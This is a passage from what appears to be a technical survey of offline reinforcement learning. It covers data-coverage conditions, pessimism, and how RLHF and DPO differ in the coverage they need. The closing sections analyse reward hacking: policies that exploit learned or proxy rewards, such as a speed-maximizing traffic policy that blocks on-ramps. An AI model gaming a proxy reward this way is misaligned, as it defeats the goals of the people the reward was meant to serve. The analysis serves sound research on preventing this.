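Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that, in general, realizability and concentrability don't suffice for any algorithm that works with value functions. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). They constructed a family of problems with S states in which the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 and F has only two functions, yet any algorithm needs on the order of S^(1/3) records.

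Only the first action matters in these problems. The safe action leads to a state with a known reward. The gamble leads at random to one of many intermediate states, or rooms. There are other rooms that the agent can't reach. A reachable room leads either to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to Y, which gives no reward. An unreachable room leads either to Z or to Y. The reward at Z makes every room equally valuable.

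| | Gamble is worse | Gamble is better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that the agent can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable room leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable room leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of room records that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of room records that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share of room records that lead to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With γ = 0.9, the safe action has a return of about 3.0, while the gamble has a return of 2.0 or 4.1. Half of the records come from rooms chosen uniformly, including those that the agent can't reach. The last three rows show that the overall frequencies are the same in both cases. The reward at Z would distinguish the cases, because it is 1/3 in one and 1 in the other, but the data contain no steps from Z. This omission doesn't affect the coefficient, since no policy reaches Z.

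The function class F doesn't help either. All the rooms have the same value, so the value function doesn't depend on which rooms are reachable, and two functions cover all the possibilities. Later actions make no difference, so F even contains the value function of every policy, which is a stronger condition than realizability.

Without a list of the reachable rooms, the learner gains information mainly when the same room appears in two records. By the birthday calculation, such repeats are rare until the number of records approaches the square root of S. Foster and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker bound: with up to (S − 5)^(1/3)/20 records, any algorithm loses an average of a quarter of the difference between the two actions in at least one of the problems.

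For a trillion states, this shows only that 500 records are too few. But if each room were a different black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, there would be 2^100 rooms, and even 500 million records would be too few. An agent that could try the gamble itself would need only a few dozen attempts to see how often it leads to X.

This result is consistent with Chen and Jiang's proof that realizability is enough for an algorithm that starts from a class of environment models that includes the correct one. Their bound grows with the logarithm of the number of models. Here each possible set of reachable rooms has its own model, so the logarithm is roughly proportional to S.

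### When additional data hide the answer

Foster and colleagues attribute the difficulty to over-coverage, in which the data include states that no policy reaches. If all the room records came from reachable rooms, the share that led to X would be 1/4 or 1/2, and a few dozen records would be enough to answer the question. The coefficient would still be 16, because the start state already has that ratio. An easy dataset and a practically useless one can therefore have the same coefficient.

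So broader data are not always better, though the harm here comes from mixing records from reachable and unreachable rooms. The learner could ignore the records from unreachable rooms if they were labelled, but they aren't, and its functions treat all rooms alike, so it can't tell which records to ignore.

One might object that real datasets don't contain unreachable states. In a second theorem, Foster and colleagues use a mixture of data from actual policies. For any C of at least 64, there are problems with a coefficient of at most C in which any algorithm needs a number of records of the order of the smallest of

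S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)).

Foster and colleagues build these problems from many layers of rooms. Rooms off the direct route lead into the next layer instead of straight to Z. Policies can reach Z, but only with a probability that is exponentially small in the number of layers, so the data almost never show its reward. The data overrepresent rooms that policies rarely reach at that point in an episode, which is a weaker form of over-coverage.

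This bound is much weaker for small coefficients. At C = 64, the middle term is only 4. It reaches a million at C = 640, but even then the bound is large only if γ is close to 1, since the last term is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9. The theorem shows that using data from real policies doesn't remove the problem in principle, but it doesn't show that every dataset with a moderate coefficient is hard to learn from.

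### Identified, but not necessarily found

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a finite concentrability coefficient means that the data distribution includes every step that any policy can reach. With unlimited records, a learner could estimate the rewards and transitions of all those steps exactly and then calculate an optimal policy. Foster and colleagues therefore note that concentrability always implies identifiability in finite problems. Under a weaker condition, where the data cover only the directions in which a list of features varies, an optimal policy can remain undetermined in a problem with two states, even with unlimited records.

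For a proxy goal, if the coefficient is finite, unlimited records would reveal every loss of intended reward that the corner-seeking policy could incur in the mazes covered, but a dataset of realistic size might not. The corridor with a table of values for every square is an easy case because the learner can treat each square separately. When the learner uses images and a function class that groups many of them together, the coefficient no longer indicates how many records are enough.

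### Stronger coverage conditions

In 2021, Xie and Jiang gave an algorithm that needs only realizability, at the price of a stronger coverage condition. Pushforward concentrability requires that

P(s′|s,a) / μ(s′) ≤ C for all s, a and s′,

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′ and μ(s′) is its probability in the data. The data must cover anything that can follow any state, even an unreachable one. Foster's example violates this because unreachable rooms lead to Z.

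The algorithm compares two candidate functions at a time. It groups state–action pairs to which both functions give nearly the same values, and treats each group as a single entry in a table. If returns range from 0 to 10 and the algorithm rounds them to the nearest 0.1, there are about 10,000 groups, regardless of the number of states. The algorithm picks a function through a tournament of these comparisons. The guarantee concerns the number of records, and Jiang and Xie consider the calculation hard for large classes of candidate functions.

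The coverage condition is also very demanding. When transitions are deterministic, P(s′|s,a) is 1 for the next state, so every state that can follow another must have a probability of at least 1/C in the data, and there can be at most C such states. The condition is therefore useful in large problems only if transitions are random enough to spread over many states.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise measure for policy evaluation, the task of estimating a given policy's return. The measure is the coefficient computed after merging states that the function class does not distinguish. In the worst case, the number of records needed grows with this aggregated coefficient. It is never larger than the pushforward coefficient but can be exponentially larger than the ordinary one.

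In their example, the policy moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it stays. States 1 and 2 look alike to the learner. Because state 1 is far more common in the data, a learner that merges the two concludes that the policy usually stays in the pair, although it leaves within two steps. After 20 steps, the merged model gives the pair a probability of almost 3%, but the pair makes up only about one in a million of the data at that step. As the episode length H increases, the ordinary coefficient grows only as H cubed, while the aggregated one grows exponentially.

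### Do whole trajectories help?

Foster's results concern data made up of separate steps, but whole trajectories contain more information. For example, a trajectory that starts with the gamble shows where a reachable room leads. Foster and colleagues left open whether such data would make learning practical in general.

Jia and colleagues prove that any algorithm for policy evaluation may need a number of trajectories that is exponential in H, even with complete trajectories from one policy, a coefficient of order H³, two actions and two candidate functions. The proof stretches each step of a hard problem into K steps. At all but the last of these, one of the two actions replaces the current state with a fresh draw from the data distribution. The policy that collects the data takes this action half the time, so the chance that the state has not been replaced by the last step is 1 in 2^(K−1).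 For K = 21, that is about one in a million. Even complete trajectories therefore contain almost no information about how one step of the original problem leads to the next.

The answer is more favourable for finding a good policy under a stronger assumption. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume that the value function of every policy is linear in d known features. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors,

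n = C⁴ H⁷ d⁴ / ε²

trajectories are then enough to find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best. Foster's example satisfies the same assumption with d = 2, so separate steps are not enough there but whole trajectories are.

The method skips states where the choice of action hardly matters and adds up the rewards until the next state where it does. This requires trajectory data, because only a trajectory links the state before a skipped stretch to the state after it. In Foster's example, the method skips every room, which leaves a direct record of how often the gamble leads to X. The two results are compatible because Jia and colleagues assume only that F contains the value function of the policy being evaluated, whereas Tkachuk and colleagues make an assumption about every policy.

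The formula is polynomial but far from practical. For C = 16, H = 20, d = 2 and ε = 1, it gives about 10^15 trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound, so a better analysis might reduce it considerably. Tkachuk and colleagues also leave open whether any algorithm can do the calculation in a reasonable time.

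## What can be learned when the data cover only one good policy?

If the data cover one good policy, a learner can do nearly as well as that policy, even when the data contain almost nothing about the alternatives. It must discount estimates that rest on few records, which it can do by choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. Theorists call this pessimism. We can see why it helps in a bandit, a problem with one state, one step and several actions called arms.

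### Three arms and a thousand records

Each arm of this bandit gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the dataset contains 1,000 past pulls. The example follows one that Jiang and Xie use.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of paying | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Pulls in the data | 100 | 2 | 898 |
| Average payment in the data | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Penalty | 0.166 | 1.171 | 0.055 |
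| Lower confidence bound | 0.514 | −0.171 | 0.555 |

A learner that picks the arm with the highest average reward picks B, because both pulls of B happened to give a reward. This happens about one time in eleven, and the learner then receives 0.40 less per pull, on average, than it would from A. Further records of A and C wouldn't correct the mistake.

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each average:

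b(a) = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n_a) ),

where k is the number of arms, n_a is the number of pulls of arm a, and δ limits the probability that any of the averages is off by more than its penalty. The table uses δ = 0.025. The learner now picks C and loses only 0.10. It misses A because 100 pulls leave too much doubt. With ten times as many pulls of every arm, and averages close to the true values, the lower bounds of A and C would be about 0.65 and 0.58, and the learner would pick A.

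A learner that picks the arm with the highest average reward in the data can do badly even when the dataset is large. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves that for every dataset size from 500 records up, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies over 90% of the data, but this learner still earns almost 0.3 less on average than it would by choosing that arm. The other arms appear so rarely in the data that a single lucky pull can easily give one of them the highest average. C* is at most 1.1 in these bandits, so even nearly perfect coverage of the best arm doesn't prevent this failure.

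### Why the loss depends only on the target

Let R(a) be the true average payment of an arm and R⁻(a) its lower confidence bound. Let a* be the best arm and â the arm with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds hold, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*).

The first inequality holds because the reward of â is at least its lower bound, and the second because no arm has a higher lower bound than â. The resulting bound on the loss depends only on the uncertainty about a*. In the example, this bound is 0.70 − 0.514 = 0.186, and the actual loss is 0.10. The lower bounds for the other arms must be valid, but they can be extremely loose. The one for B, for example, is below zero, which is lower than any possible reward.

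The argument also works with any other arm in place of a*. If the data contained no pulls of A, the learner would still do at most 0.045 worse than C.

A learner that goes by averages could pick any arm, so the corresponding bound depends on the largest error among all the arms. In a bandit, an arm's concentrability coefficient is 1 divided by its share of the data, which gives 10 for A, 500 for B and about 1.1 for C. C* is therefore 10 and C_all is 500. Both learners have the same 1,000 records and the same C*, yet one loses 0.10 and the other 0.40. A guarantee based on C* therefore depends on the learner being pessimistic as well as on the data.

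In a Markov decision process, policies take the place of arms. The size of the penalty is then harder to work out, because a policy's coefficient depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. Jiang and Xie describe a way round this. For each policy, the learner keeps every value function whose Bellman error in the data is small enough to be due to chance. The lowest return that any of these functions gives the policy is its lower bound. The loss relative to a target policy π is then at most of the order of

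V_max / (1 − γ) × √( C^π ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where V_max is the largest possible return, F the class of value functions, Π the class of policies and n the number of records. Without pessimism, the same formula has C_all in place of C^π. In the earlier table with four entries, pessimism replaces a coefficient of at least 90 with one of 1.14.

Searching all policies this way is rarely feasible. Algorithms that need less computation subtract a penalty from every estimate while computing the value function. A rarely recorded step then gets a low estimated value, and so does any route through it. The loss is at most twice the discounted sum of the penalties along the target policy's path.

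### From expert data to exploratory data

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* shows how fast a pessimistic learner's expected loss shrinks, and how small any learner could make it in the worst case. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, and a contextual bandit is a bandit in which the agent first sees a randomly drawn state.

| Problem | Loss of the pessimistic learner | Limit for any learner |
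|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/n) | √(C*/n) |
| Contextual bandit, S ≥ 2 | √(S(C* − 1)/n) + S/n | √(S(C* − 1)/n) + S/n |
| Markov decision process | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵n)) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³n)) + S/((1 − γ)²n) |

In the contextual bandit, the term S/n comes from states in which the data never show the best action. The square root comes from errors in the estimated rewards. It contains C* − 1 because these errors matter only to the extent that the data mix other actions with the best one. With 100 states and 10,000 records, the formula gives these losses:

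| C* | 1 | 1.01 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

With expert data, where C* is 1, the learner only has to copy the expert, and doubling the number of records halves the loss. With exploratory data collected by choosing at random among ten actions, C* is 10, and halving the loss takes about four times as many records. But C* is also 10 if the person collecting the data acts correctly one time in ten and otherwise always makes the same mistake, so a large C* doesn't prove that anyone explored.

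Imitation, which copies the most common action and ignores rewards, can beat pessimism in a bandit with a single state. If C* is below 2, the best arm accounts for more than half of the expected pulls. At C* = 1.5, 200 records bring the imitator's expected loss below 0.00001. Above C* = 2, imitation can fail completely. With two or more states, it can fail at any C* above 1, because the policy that produced the data may be right in most states and usually wrong in a few. For every C* between 1 and 2, there is a contextual bandit in which the imitator loses at least C* − 1, even with unlimited data. In the same bandit, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks to zero as the data grow, because it also uses the rewards.

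With no penalty, the learner picks the arm with the highest average reward, while a very large penalty makes it pick the arm with the most pulls. In a single-state bandit, no fixed penalty setting is best for both small and large C*, but in a contextual bandit with at least two states, one rule for setting the penalty is nearly optimal for every C*.

For Markov decision processes, the two columns don't quite match. When C* is within about 1/n of 1, the learner's loss falls to S/((1 − γ)⁴n), which shrinks with n at the same fast rate as imitation. For C* between that range and about 1.1, the paper leaves a gap but conjectures that the pessimistic learner is optimal. The columns also depend differently on γ. For five states, γ = 0.9, C* = 2 and a loss of 0.1, the learner's formula gives 100 million records, while the limit for any learner gives about 500,000.

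For bandits, the paper also gives a bound with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the loss is at most

2 √( C* ln(2k/δ) / n ), provided that n ≥ 8C* ln(1/δ).

With three arms, C* = 10 and δ = 0.025, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 takes about 22,000 records. At C* = 1.1, about 2,400 are enough. For the 1,000 records in the example, the formula guarantees only that the loss is below 0.47, although the learner's actual loss was 0.10.

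### Which function classes are enough?

These rates apply to problems small enough for the learner to treat every state separately. In larger problems, the guarantee again depends on what the learner's function classes contain. The table shows which combinations are enough to learn a good policy from a reasonable number of records.

| The data cover | The function classes contain | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
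| Every policy | Q* and the Bellman backup of every candidate | Yes |
| Every policy | The value function of every policy | No |
| The target policy | The value function of every policy, and every backup under the target policy | Yes |
| A regularized optimal policy | Its value function and its density ratio | Yes |
| The optimal policy | Q* and the Bellman backup of every candidate | No |

A policy's density ratio is the function d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a), and C^π is its maximum. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) use a class of such functions instead of assuming completeness. Their learner looks for an occupancy measure with the highest average reward, subject to the constraint that the agent arrives in each state as often as it leaves. It writes the occupancy measure as a density ratio w times μ, so it can estimate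 every average from the data. A second function, v, penalizes violations of the constraint in each state. The final policy reweights the recorded actions by w.

This method needs regularization, here a penalty on occupancy measures that differ from the data. Without it, the learner can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose that going left leads to a room that gives a reward of 1, while going right leads to a room with two buttons, only one of which gives a reward of 1. The data include both first moves but no button presses. An agent that knows which button gives the reward can get 1 in either room, so the correct value function rates both moves equally. The learner may then go right, where it has to guess which button to press. The penalty makes the solution unique and rules out this mistake.

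Foster and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply to this method. In their example, a class containing the correct density ratio would need a function for each possible set of reachable rooms, and its size would account for the large number of records.

Under these weak assumptions, the error falls slowly as data are added. Jiang and Xie give the number of records needed as proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the error ε takes 64 times as many. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, study a version with added constraints, such as safety limits, and show that a method of this kind can settle on a false solution even if its function classes contain the correct one. If the function classes also contain the value function of every policy, they obtain the more usual rate of 1/ε².

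### Why knowing the optimal values is not enough

The last row of the table comes from _On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage_ (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026), which proves that realizability of Q* and Bellman completeness don't suffice when the data cover only the optimal policy. Its example has a coefficient of at most 2 and a class of four functions.

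The agent first chooses between two actions, u and v. One pays 1 with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ, where Δ is small. The slightly better action leads to a random state in group B, and the other to a random state in group A. Every state in a group leads to the same final state, where the agent chooses among x, y and z:

| | z | x and y |
|---|---|---|
| After group A | Pays 0 | One pays 1 and the other −2 |
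| After group B | Pays 1 | Neither is better than z |

The data contain only z in the final states. An agent that knew everything could earn 1 at the end of either route, so the optimal values of u and v differ only by Δ. The learner doesn't know whether x or y is the good action after group A, and guessing would lose 0.5 on average, so it should stick to z. If it does, it loses 1 + Δ by taking the wrong first action, and half of that on average by picking between u and v at random.

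To choose correctly, the learner has to find out which first action leads to group B. It could compare the rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or wait until the same middle state appears both after a first action and before a final state, which takes about √S records. With Δ = 0.001 and a trillion states, each method needs around a million records. The function class doesn't help, because every middle state has an optimal value of 1. Recording whole trajectories would solve this example, but Liu and colleagues construct longer examples in which that isn't enough.

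A class that contained the value function of every policy would reveal the groups, because always choosing z has value 0 from states in group A and 1 from states in group B. Such a class would need to be very large, since the learner doesn't know which states belong to which group.

Liu and colleagues conclude that when learning from partial data, estimating the values and deciding safely under the remaining uncertainty are separate problems. The second problem becomes manageable if the best action is clearly better than the next best in every state, or if the objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy.

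They also show that pessimism can mean two different things. Suppose the data leave two possibilities: either x is worth 1 and y is worth 0, or x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. One kind of pessimistic learner assumes the possibility whose best action is worth less, which is the second, so it chooses y and may lose 1. The other kind compares the worst value of each action, 0.49 for x and 0 for y, so it chooses x and loses at most 0.02. Choosing by worst value is safer here, but it requires the learner to evaluate policies that may not be optimal, which a class of optimal value functions doesn't generally allow.

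### Planning for the worst model or the average one

A learner can also be pessimistic about models of the environment. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, credit Uehara and Sun with an objective that picks the policy with the highest return under its least favourable model, among all models consistent with the data. By the same argument as for the bandit, the loss is at most the difference between the target policy's true return and its return under its least favourable model. This way of judging coverage can be less strict than the maximum ratio, because a step missing from the data does no harm if every model consistent with the data predicts the same result for it.

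"Worst case" can refer to return or to regret, and the two lead to different choices. Suppose a known arm has an average return of 0.5 and an unseen arm's average return could be anything from 0 to 1. The known arm has the better worst-case return. Each arm has a worst-case regret of 0.5, but choosing between them with equal probability reduces it to 0.25.

Ni and colleagues argue for averaging over models instead. In their example, the dataset contains only pulls of an arm that pays half the time, and the agent then gets 100 pulls of its own. A pessimistic agent with a large enough penalty on uncertainty never tries the other arm. A Bayesian agent, which maximizes its average return over the plausible models, tries the other arm for a while and keeps the better one. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic agent if the other arm is bad and much better if it is good. If the other arm's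 chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that knew this chance would average 0.625 per pull, compared with the pessimistic agent's 0.5.

Ni and colleagues define coverage ratios for the pessimistic and Bayesian approaches. The pessimistic ratio can grow without limit, but averaging over the plausible models keeps the Bayesian ratio bounded. Across 33 benchmark datasets, their Bayesian algorithm performed about as well as leading pessimistic ones and achieved the best results to date on 7. In realistic tasks, it did best when the data came from poor policies, or from mediocre ones with moderate coverage.

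The advantage depends on a reasonable prior and on being allowed to experiment after training. In medicine and other settings that motivate offline learning, the designer may want to prevent the system from trying unseen actions.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Many methods, including those that train language models on human feedback, subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The usual penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies divided by a parameter η, so a small η keeps the learned policy close to the reference. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, prove that this changes the rate. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of trajectories that their two algorithms need is at most of the order of

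- η e^{ηH(H+1)} H⁸ S A C*_η / ε without pessimism, and
- η H⁷ S A C*_η / ε with pessimism.

C*_η is the coefficient of the optimal policy for the penalized objective. Halving ε now only doubles the number of trajectories needed. Pessimism isn't necessary for this rate, but it removes the exponential factor, which is about 10¹³ for H = 5 and η = 1.

The comparison with 1/ε² is less favourable than it looks, because ε measures loss on the penalized objective, not on reward alone. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among A actions, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective can earn up to H ln(A)/η less reward than the best policy. To guarantee that this gap is at most ε, we have to increase η in proportion to 1/ε, and the bound with pessimism then grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

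Coverage also means something different with the penalty, because the penalized optimum gives some probability to every action that the reference policy takes. The data must therefore include all of these actions, even the ones that earn little reward, in the states that the penalized optimum visits.

### Pessimism in neural networks

Practical algorithms only approximate the pessimism in these theorems. Jiang and Xie explain that finding the lowest value consistent with the data is a nested optimization problem, which is difficult to tune with neural networks. Subtracting a penalty at every step requires an uncertainty estimate for every state and action, which is hard to get outside simple linear models. A common shortcut computes the penalty by treating the network's last layer as fixed features, but the guarantee no longer holds.

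Penalizing the KL divergence from the policy that collected the data isn't a full substitute either. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the action ratio, so making an action 1,000 times as likely raises the logarithm by only 6.9. The ratios also multiply over an episode, as they do in importance sampling.

Online training often does the opposite of pessimism, since many algorithms steer the agent toward states it has rarely visited. The mouse in its simulated mazes may learn this way. If its training data have a small C* for the cheese-seeking policy, a suitable pessimistic learner could use them to find a policy that earns nearly as much reward, but this guarantees nothing about the policy the mouse itself will learn.

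## What does coverage guarantee when the reward is learned or wrong?

The guarantees so far assume that the recorded rewards are correct. But designers often learn a reward from human judgements or write down a rough substitute, and either can be wrong. A reward with a small average error on the data still leads to a good policy if the data cover every policy well, but it can lead to a very bad one if the data cover only the best policy.

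### From reward error to regret

Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, and η the mean absolute error E_μ[|r̂ − r|] on the data. Let J(π) be a policy's return under r and Ĵ(π) its return under r̂. A return is occupancy times reward, divided by 1 − γ, so the change-of-measure inequality gives

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ E_{d^π}[|r̂ − r|] / (1 − γ) ≤ C^π η / (1 − γ).

Now let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best policy for the learned one. The regret of π̂ has three parts:

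J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part can't be positive, because no policy does better than π̂ under r̂. Each of the other two parts is at most C_all η / (1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2 C_all η / (1 − γ).

With C_all = 50, η = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, every policy's estimated return is within 50 × 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.5 of its true return, and the regret is at most 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 10, so the regret is at most a tenth of that range. For any discount factor, the bound on regret as a fraction of the range is 2 C_all η.

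The derivation doesn't depend on where r̂ comes from. If r̂ is the reward for a proxy goal that an agent pursues, η measures how much r̂ differs from the intended reward on the training data.

### When only the target is covered

The same three parts give a slightly sharper bound, (C* + C^π̂) η / (1 − γ). Single-policy concentrability limits C* but not C^π̂, the coefficient of the policy that the optimizer picks. As in fitted Q-iteration, the optimizer also tends to pick policies whose value is overestimated.

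In the earlier table with four entries, entry 4 makes up 1% of the data. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 on entries 1 and 2 and 0 on the other two. The learned reward is correct except on entry 4, where it is 1, so η is 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the two policies in the table have these returns:

| | Optimal policy | Other policy |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1.14 | 90 |
| Return under the learned reward | 5 | 9.5 |
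| Return under the true reward | 5 | 0.5 |

The optimizer picks the other policy and has a regret of 4.5, even though the estimate for the optimal policy is exactly right. If the data lacked entry 4, η would be 0 and the regret could still be 4.5.

A learner that was pessimistic about the reward would avoid this mistake, and its regret would depend only on C*, as in the bandit. Optimizing a single learned reward does not include this pessimism. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) reports several training runs, with and without a KL penalty, in which performance on the learned reward and on the true reward moved in opposite directions. The two moved together when the learner was restricted to actions that the data supported.

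### Two ways to learn from preferences

Developers of language models often learn a reward by asking people which of two responses to a prompt they prefer. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))),

so a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. They then train the language model to maximize the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The language model generates new responses throughout this training, and the reward model scores them.

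Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a reward model. The best policy for the penalized objective satisfies

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt x,

so every policy has an implicit reward. DPO adjusts the policy until its implicit reward fits the recorded comparisons, without generating any new responses.

Because both methods start from the same objective, some early work treated them as equivalent. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that they need different kinds of coverage. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned or implicit reward on responses from the reference model, the loss on the penalized objective is at most of the order of

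- C_glo √ε for DPO, and
- C_loc √ε for RLHF.

C_glo is the all-policy coefficient, with the reference model as the data distribution. C_loc covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The proof compares the errors on two responses, one from the optimal policy and one from the learned policy. Each response contributes a density ratio, so the coefficient appears without a square root.

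As with the branching episodes earlier, C_glo can't be smaller than the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text.

### A response that the reference model never gives

Song and colleagues show that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model gives the first two with probability 0.5 each and never gives the third. Let the first two have a true reward of 0, and let β be 0.1. If a policy gives each of them a probability of about 0.452, their implicit reward is 0.1 × log(0.452/0.5), or about −0.01, so the policy's error on the data is tiny. But the policy gives the third response the remaining 9.5%, which makes both its KL divergence from the reference model and its loss on the penalized objective infinite.

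This infinite loss comes from the penalty. If the third response has a reward of −1, the expected reward falls by only 0.095. However, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the first two responses' probabilities, so a policy that keeps this ratio but gives the third response 99% of the time fits the comparisons just as well.

RLHF can't move the policy this far from the reference model if the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, which developers can ensure by clipping it. No policy's expected learned reward can then exceed the reference model's by more than 2R′. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is therefore at most 2R′/β, because beyond that the KL penalty would exceed the gain in reward.

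The local condition can still be demanding. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, it includes policies with a KL divergence of up to 20 from the reference model. Such a policy could put half its probability on a response that is e^40 times less likely under the reference model. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that C_loc is reasonably small. They conjecture that coverage of the optimal policy alone is not enough for RLHF, because a KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism. Explicit pessimism would be enough, but the known algorithm requires too much computation for language models. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a chi-squared penalty in a method similar to DPO, and the main terms of its regret bound depend on how well the data cover the target policy.

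DPO can learn to favor a good response that is missing from the data if the model generalizes correctly. Song and colleagues give an example with linear features in which DPO raises the probability of the unseen best response and lowers the probabilities of the recorded ones. This may explain why DPO often makes both preferred and rejected responses less likely. Without shared features, the probability can go to a bad response instead.

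### Adding new responses without new labels

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), also from Song and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss on the recorded comparisons and adds a KL penalty estimated from the model's own new responses. These responses need no labels, so HyPO doesn't need a reward model either.

| Task and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
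| The same model: KL divergence from the reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| The same model: KL divergence from the reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat, 8 billion parameters: AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| The same model: MT-Bench score | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The chat model scored 26.0% and 8.10 before either kind of training, so HyPO improved the first score and left the second almost unchanged, while DPO made the second worse. In summarization, where GPT-4 judged the summaries, HyPO still had a lower win rate than standard RLHF. The results fit the theory, but the experiments didn't vary coverage, so they don't show that coverage caused the difference between HyPO and DPO.

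### How on-policy data improve coverage

In RLHF as described above, the reward model still depends on the old comparisons, even though the responses are new. Another option is to collect new comparisons of the model's latest responses after each round of training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that does this.

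They assume that the target policy differs from the starting model by a weighted sum of known features. Their coverage coefficient compares how much these features vary under the target and under the model that generates the responses. It can be much smaller than the largest density ratio. Let C(r) be the worst coefficient of any model whose weights are within distance r of the target's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a round with n comparisons changes the distance from r to

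r_new = √( C(r) / n ).

A smaller distance improves coverage, which makes the next round more informative. In the worst case C(r) is around e^{2r}. With a starting distance of 5 and 50,000 comparisons per round, the formula gives:

| Round | Distance before | Coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 3.8 | 0.0087 |
| 3 | 0.0087 | 1.02 | 0.0045 |

If all 150,000 comparisons came from the starting model, the distance would be 0.38. Reducing it to 0.0045 would take about 1.1 billion comparisons. More generally, Kim and colleagues prove that any offline method may need on the order of C/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the target, where C is the starting coefficient. The on-policy method needs only about R²/ε² or C log(R/ε), whichever is larger, where R is the upper limit on the size of the weights. It still needs about C comparisons in the first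 round, so it can't make up for extremely poor coverage in the starting model.

A variant removes this dependence by taking half of its samples from a fixed set of prompts and responses, which the designer chooses so that every feature varies. It needs only two rounds, but the designer must know the features and calculate a distribution over responses for every prompt. In experiments on language models, on-policy DPO outperformed the offline version and improved steadily from round to round.

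All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Kim and colleagues note that if the labeller makes systematic mistakes, the model ends up with the labeller's preferences. Repeated training on a fixed reward model can also amplify the reward model's errors. If each round measures the KL penalty from the previous round's model, then after K rounds the probabilities are proportional to π_ref exp(K r̂/β), and the model eventually gives only the response with the highest learned reward, even if that reward is overestimated.

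### Penalizing changes in occupancy

A designer who can't correct the reward can still limit how far the policy moves from one whose behaviour is known. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive like people. But a policy that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

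Suppose the correlation is ρ, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus an unrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Therefore

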